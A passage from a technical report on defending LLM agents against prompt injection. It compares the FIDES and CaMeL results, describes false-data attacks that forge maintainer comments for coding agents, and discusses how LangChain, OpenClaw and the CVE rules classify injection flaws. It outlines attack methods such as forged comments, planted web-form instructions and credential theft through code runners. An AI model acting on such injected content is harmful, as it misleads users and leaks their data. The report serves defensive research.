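The 8% advantage that Costa and colleagues report for FIDES is over a basic agent with the same policy checks. Their results with GPT-4o also show how much both lose compared with an undefended agent:

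| AgentDojo tasks | Share whose steps depend on the data | Completed with no defence | Completed with policy checks only | Completed with FIDES and policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 43% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A simple average of the four rows is 84% for the undefended agent and 50% for FIDES. Banking and Slack lost the most, and they also have the most tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file.

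The travel results have a different cause, since few of those tasks depend on the data in this way. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables that FIDES substituted for text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of these tests, so the figures don't measure how much those answers would help.

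In the same results, a stricter planner allowed no real attacks even with the policy checks off, an exception to the claim that attacks then got past every design. This planner kept tool results in variables and could never read their contents. It completed only 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the group.

### False data without an instruction

All of these designs are meant to stop untrusted text from acting as an instruction. Choi and colleagues studied a different attack, in which the text is disguised as trusted data. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to read a public discussion and apply only the fix that a maintainer of the project recommends. An attacker can format a comment so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment by a maintainer. The agent then does what the developer asked, but uses the attacker's command as the fix. The attack worked against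 Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and the companies behind all three have acknowledged the reports.

In SQL injection, hostile input must match the database's syntax exactly, so a program can escape the special characters. A language model may accept an approximate imitation of a data format, so escaping doesn't reliably work. When Choi and colleagues removed every character that might mislead the model, the attacks on one common format nearly stopped. But the share of legitimate questions answered correctly fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths use the same characters.

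They then ran 108 such attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% |
| Classifier on incoming text (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Model that checks actions against the user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
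| CaMeL in normal mode | 23.1% |
| Policies on tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

A fixed plan helps little here because the attacker doesn't need to change it. In the file-sharing example, a forged entry in the notes could give the quarantined model the wrong address for the client. CaMeL can stop this only if the interpreter keeps the untrusted label on the address and the policy rejects it. The strict mode result shows that this can work, but strict mode completed only 36.5% of legitimate tasks.

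The random codes are a partial fix that disrupts the agent's work much less, and the agent still completed 83.3% of legitimate tasks with them. The framework adds an unpredictable code to each field name, so an attacker can't easily forge a field. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, uses random codes for the buttons and links on a page, and a related attack that worked on three other web agents failed against it. But the codes don't help when an attacker adds a false entry to a list that the agent then totals.

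Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that even when the plan is fixed, hostile data can still change the content of an email. They aim to stop it from triggering new actions. That may be enough for a weekly summary that the user will read anyway, but in a payment, the amount and account number matter as much as the decision to pay.

### Who writes the policies and who approves the exceptions

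A policy for `share_file` is easy to state, but a company's agent may have 50 tools, and a safe rule for one tool may depend on data from another. Choi and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle and know of no practical way to generate detailed policies automatically with high accuracy. Progent, which can use a model to help write policies, still let through more than a fifth of their attacks.

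Costa and colleagues' work suggests that the burden may be smaller, because three general policies covered all the tools in AgentDojo. But those policies depended on correct labels, and Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is reasonable for comparing designs, but a developer securing a real product doesn't have a list of the fields that attackers will use, and so may leave a gap by marking too few or block legitimate work by marking too many.

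When a policy is too strict, the usual remedy is to ask the user for approval. These requests tire people, and Choi and colleagues found that they can also be misleading. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click something without identifying it, and the coding agents cited the forged comment to justify their commands, so a user could read the requests carefully and still approve the attack.

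Tracking where data came from could improve these requests. When CaMeL asks whether to share the budget with an address, it could also say that the address came from notes that outsiders can edit, which would give the user a specific reason to check.

### What Microsoft and Google have released

Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 20 May 2026) describes FIDES as middleware, meaning code that runs between the agent's steps. FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and automatically carries the labels through tool calls. The framework's documentation also lists a confidentiality label for data tied to a user's identity.

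This gives application developers a maintained version of the mechanism, so they don't have to build one from a research paper. But in its security guidance for the framework, Microsoft says developers are responsible for checking inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools for their own situation. It presents FIDES as an addition to those practices.

In another post, Microsoft describes prototypes that apply the same approach to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and to MCP. One of its examples is the leak through GitHub's MCP server. In that case, a client would still depend on the server for the labels.

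Google has adopted less of the design in Chrome. Google says CaMeL and the dual-LLM design partly inspired its User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks each action the browser agent proposes. But the main planning model still reads web pages, which Google says makes it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about each proposed action and can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal.

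Keeping page content away from the critic makes it much harder for a hostile page to influence the critic directly. The agent can also plan as it reads, which avoids CaMeL's main drawback. However, the critic is a model making a judgement, so it can't guarantee that it will block every forbidden action. It may also have difficulty with false data, since an action based on a forged button or comment can still fit the user's goal. Chrome also limits the damage by restricting the agent to websites relevant to its task. Ordinary code can enforce this rule once something has decided which sites are relevant.

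## How projects decide what to fix, announce and support

Most agent frameworks lack defenses like CaMeL or FIDES, so an attacker can usually find some text that makes an agent built on one misbehave. A maintainer who receives a report of such an attack has to decide whether it is a vulnerability in the framework. That decision determines whether anyone writes a patch, publishes an advisory and applies the fix to older versions.

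### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

In February 2026, LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* listed "prompt injection without demonstrated exploitability" among the reports it would usually reject. In July, LangChain opened a separate programme for its open-source code on Intigriti, a platform that receives and checks vulnerability reports. Under the programme's rules, manipulating a model is not a vulnerability by itself, because frameworks aren't designed to prevent it. An injection counts only if it is used to exploit a flaw in the framework's own code.

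The serialization flaw from December 2025 would meet that condition because the injection delivered data that LangChain's loader mishandled, but the attack on the email assistant would not, since no part of the framework malfunctioned.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. Its *Security trust model* sets a similar rule, under which maintainers close reports of prompt injection without action if the injection doesn't also bypass a policy, a login check or a sandbox. An earlier policy seems to have excluded prompt injection altogether.

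One OpenClaw advisory describes a case that does qualify. The agent has a tool for changing the program's settings, and the maintainers had promised that the model could not use it to change settings reserved for the person running the program. They enforced this with a blocklist, but OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that the program gained new settings the list didn't cover. A model under prompt injection could then change how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials.

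Under this rule, a project that sets fewer boundaries can have fewer official vulnerabilities. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, and the maintainers call this intentional. Another version of the OpenClaw policy adds that the sandbox is off by default. If a hostile message makes such an agent delete files, the attack may cross no boundary, in which case the maintainers would close the report.

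LangChain's rules leave a similar gap. They exclude flaws that appear only after a developer relaxes a secure default, but everyone who uses LangChain's table-analysing agent has had to relax one by setting `allow_dangerous_code=True`. LangChain might still accept a report about such a flaw, because it also asks for flaws in commonly used configurations. The February policy also excludes langchain-experimental, so LangChain no longer accepts reports about PALChain, which the maintainers had earlier moved to that package.

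Larger vendors' decisions on individual flaws are consistent with this, although they are less informative than a written policy. GCVE reproduces GitLab's record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab's own product that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. Microsoft also gave EchoLeak a CVE, and both flaws exposed private data to someone with no right to it. According to GCVE, Amazon has also published a record for its Strands agent tools that lists prompt injection as the weakness and links to a fixed version, 0.8.0.

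### The weakness entry and the CVE rules

Amazon and GitLab both filed their flaws under CWE-1427, an entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which catalogues types of flaw rather than individual ones. *CWE-1427* places the fault in prompt construction. It covers software that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions.

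MITRE rates cleaning the input as highly effective. In its first example, a program inserts two weakness identifiers into a prompt, and the fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because every valid identifier has the same simple form. Emails don't, so the rating seems far too optimistic for an agent that reads them. MITRE also notes that indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as trusting a third party's data, so the entry may not be the right label for many attacks on agents.

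CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 29 vulnerabilities in mid-November 2026. Many more vulnerabilities involve prompt injection, but the people who categorize them often do so by the sink, the operation where malicious input takes effect. For example, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain package* describes one attack as SQL injection, although it reached the database through prompt injection.

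The 29 also differ greatly in severity. One concerns how the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix loads instruction files, and a linked report connects this behavior to command execution. Another lets a logged-in user of OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, read its hidden system prompt. LangChain would probably reject a report like the second.

CVE numbers come from organisations called CVE numbering authorities, which include vendors, open-source projects and security companies. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), and several of these rules affect prompt injection:

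| Rule for assigners | Likely effect on prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Bypassing an imperfect detector is not normally a vulnerability | Getting an email past a classifier doesn't earn a CVE by itself |
| Insecure default settings usually are vulnerabilities | A dangerous tool that is on by default may qualify |
| Well-documented settings that a user chose to change usually aren't | Langroid's `full_eval=True` would not normally qualify |
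| The type of technology can't be the only reason for a decision | An assigner can't refuse a CVE just because a model is involved |
| Assigners should assign a CVE when they can't reach a clear decision | Borderline injections should get one |

Assigners should also generally accept a supplier's statement that its own product has a vulnerability, so Langroid's maintainers could still get a CVE for the trusted mode. The last rule is harder to reconcile with the CVE Program's advice to AI companies in a pilot not to assign a CVE if the exposed installation is unsupported or has little relevance to real-world security.

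A project that acts as its own numbering authority gets the first chance to assign a CVE, but it can't veto one. If a flaw is already public and the project declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE programme decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If that body decides it is, it must direct another organisation to assign the CVE. Application developers may therefore see a CVE for a flaw that the framework's maintainers never intend to fix.

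The same rules offer a way to settle disputes like the one over MCP's STDIO feature. If a shared function can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE; otherwise, one CVE covers them all. Anthropic's view that developers should check the command implies separate CVEs, while OX Security's complaint about the design fits a single CVE better.

### Who writes a patch, and who needs to know

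The case for a narrow scope is that maintainers could not resolve many of these reports by changing code. If a maintainer accepted "the model followed instructions on a web page" as a flaw in the framework, every version would count as vulnerable, with no fixed release available. Scanners would flag every release, and developers would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

Each report also takes time to assess. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, where participants reported sharply higher workloads and little relief from automation. Stig Palmquist, speaking for CPAN, the archive of Perl software, said that maintainers were receiving more duplicates and false positives, and that the length of AI-written reports made real findings harder to assess. He and Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation wanted reports to include a demonstration,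 tests and, where possible, a proposed patch.

Few figures show how many vulnerability reports agent frameworks receive. OpenClaw cites the volume of AI-generated scanner findings as a reason for requiring vetted reports, and it has no budget to pay for reports. LangChain rejects reports written mainly by AI unless a person has checked them and the attack has been shown to work. Across all software, assigners published an average of 174 CVEs a day in early 2026, up from 132 a day in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). These figures exclude the reports that maintainers read and reject.

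At the forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. That is a good reason to fix a missing path check without debate, but it doesn't help with a prompt injection that no patch can fix.

The case for a broad scope is that other people may need to act even when the maintainers can't. Under the CVE Program rules, assigners should publish a vulnerability that requires action or a risk assessment by others, and assign a CVE whether or not a fix exists. A developer who learns that calendar invitations can reliably take over an agent could remove a tool or narrow its credentials. If the maintainer closes the report quietly, the developer may never find out.

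LangChain could make this worse by asking researchers not to disclose vulnerability information without written consent. It isn't clear whether the request covers reports that LangChain has rejected as not being vulnerabilities.

Maintainers can still disclose a risk they decide not to patch. Some LangChain repositories include a `THREAT_MODEL.md` file that lists their trust boundaries and the risks the maintainers have accepted. This seems a reasonable compromise for an injection with no available fix, but scanners generally match software against CVE records, so developers have to find and read the file themselves.

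### One application built on two frameworks

A flaw may also belong to the application rather than the framework. According to CVE Board minutes (2025), a working group drafting guidance on CVEs for AI products said that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and compared the two versions. Both used the same instructions, models and tools. One agent dealt with the customer, a second read financial news, and a third managed the customer's shares and ran code to draw charts.

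They tried nine attacks on both versions and concluded that most of the weaknesses came from design, configuration and unsafe tools, not from either framework. The first two columns below summarise their results, and the third is inferred from the remedies they list.

| Attack | Main remedies listed | Who could apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the agents, their instructions or their tool descriptions (three attacks) | Stricter prompts and content filters | Application developer |
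| Reach a private server through the web reader | Prompts, filters and checks on the tool's input | Tool author or application developer |
| Steal files or a cloud credential through the code runner (two attacks) | Prompts, filters and a stricter sandbox | Application developer, or the framework through its defaults |
| Extract a database table through SQL injection | Prompts, filters, input checks and scanning of the tool | Tool author |
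| Read another customer's data | Scanning of the tool | Tool author |
| Leak the conversation through a hostile web page | Stricter prompts and content filters | Application developer, but only partly |

A patch to CrewAI or AutoGen would not have fixed most of these flaws. For instance, the database tool returned another customer's data because it didn't check whose data it was fetching. The tool's developer has to add that check because the framework can't determine which customer owns which record.

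But the experiment was likely to find shared weaknesses, because the researchers gave both versions the same design and tools. It doesn't rule out that a safer framework could have prevented some of the attacks. Both versions used CrewAI's own web reader, which could reach any address on the internal network. CrewAI's maintainers later treated similar access in their tools as a flaw and added a shared check. A framework that ran code in a container without network access by default could also have prevented the theft of the cloud credential.

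The results support giving application developers most of the repair work, while framework maintainers remain responsible for the tools and defaults they supply. LangChain tells developers to assume that a model will do anything its credentials allow, including delete data.

### How many clean runs a behavioural test needs

After a maintainer changes the prompt or adds a classifier, it is hard to tell whether the change worked, because the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the fix works.

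Suppose that an attack still succeeds 1% of the time after the patch. The chance that one run is clean is 0.99, and the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the maintainer needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The maintainer therefore needs 299 clean runs in a row. The same calculation gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after a smaller or larger test:

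| Runs without a successful attack | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A good patch can easily fail this test. If attacks against it succeed 0.5% of the time, the chance of 299 runs without a successful attack is only about 22%. A maintainer who decides in advance to allow one successful attack needs 473 runs to support the same claim.

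At the GitInject price of about $0.32 per refused attack, 299 runs cost about $96, which most companies could afford. But testing 20 attacks on five models would take 29,900 runs and cost nearly $9,600, which a volunteer project might not have.

The calculation also assumes independent runs. The all-or-nothing results in GitInject suggest that repeating the same attack text may add little information. Rewording the attack gives more varied evidence, but the result then applies only to the kinds of wording tested.

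MITRE advises developers to run each test several times and to retest whenever the model or its weights change. A framework maintainer can't do this for every model that application developers might choose. Changing the system prompt or a tool description also alters what the model reads, so the 299 runs are evidence only about the old version.

### Why a test at the sink lasts longer

Maintainers can test a sink without running a model. For a file tool, they can attempt a write outside its permitted folder and confirm that the tool blocks it. The code returns the same result each time for the same input and conditions, so one run is enough for that input. The project can repeat the test after every code change at almost no cost, and the result still holds when a developer switches models.

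O'Reilly gives the example of an agent that approves invoices under a fixed limit of $50,000. If an injection causes the model to try to approve $1.2 million, ordinary code compares the amount with the limit and rejects the request, without needing to determine why the model made it. The check works only when the action is structured, with the amount in its own field. A limit on payments also doesn't control what generated code does.

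A passing test also can't show that the rule it checks is right. In 2025, researchers at Noma found that an attacker could plant instructions in a web form and get Salesforce's Agentforce to send customer data to a domain on its allowlist. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers bought the domain for about five dollars. A test checking that data went only to allowlisted domains would have passed. A test can also miss another route to the same sink, as in PraisonAI.

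A maintainer can reasonably promise that a function will never write outside a given folder, but not that an agent will never follow instructions from an untrusted source. This may be partly why LangChain and OpenClaw accept reports of security boundaries being crossed but reject those about the model's behaviour alone.

### Older versions and slow upgrades

Once a fix works, maintainers must decide which versions get it. A backport adapts a fix to an older release line, for people who can't move to the newest one. LangChain backported its December fix to one older line. GitLab fixed its private-issue leak in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 (GCVE). The flaw dated back to version 16.0, so customers on lines older than 17.6 still had to make a larger upgrade.

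Each release line needs its own patch and tests. This is manageable for a path check because the same test can run on all three lines in seconds. A prompt change is harder to support because the surrounding prompt may differ in each line, and the maintainer would need 299 clean runs for each.

Projects eventually stop supporting old code, but applications may keep using it. LangChain doesn't accept reports about deprecated features or versions that no longer receive security updates. Some projects give notice first, as MCP does with its twelve-month deprecation period. Under the CVE Program rules, assigners should still issue CVEs for products that no longer receive fixes, and the record must carry a tag if it covers only such products. Developers then know they have to replace the software because no patch is coming.

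Even a supported fix reaches an application only when its developer installs it. Developers commonly pin each library to an exact version, so the vulnerable version stays in place until someone changes the pin, as with pinned GitHub actions. The developer may not be able to change it right away if another library in the application requires the old version. Claude Code avoids most of this delay by updating automatically, but a framework can't safely do the same.

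The early steps have published targets or measurements, but the last one doesn't seem to:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| LangChain validates a critical report after Intigriti has checked it | Target of 2 working days |
| LangChain validates a medium or low report | Target of 15 working days |
| Maintainers of popular agent projects attempt a fix (Shen and colleagues) | Half within 11 days |
| An assigner publishes the record after disclosing the CVE number | 24 hours recommended, 72 hours at most |
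| Applications install the fixed framework | No published measurement found |

As with MCP's SDKs, download counts can't fill this gap. Researchers could measure how long public repositories take to change their pinned versions after a security release. This would miss commercial products, but it would show whether a release that also changes defaults, as LangChain's did, is adopted more slowly than one that contains only the fix.

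Some developers also don't realise that they need to upgrade. At the CVE Program's forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flaw in a library to the products that contain it. The CVE Program recommends that records list fixed versions but doesn't require it, so it allows a record like CrewAI's, with no fixed release.

Users of the finished product are even less likely to know. Products that use the same vulnerable library share a single CVE. Someone using an assistant built on LangChain may not know that it contains LangChain, and so depends on the assistant's developer to install the fix and tell them about it.
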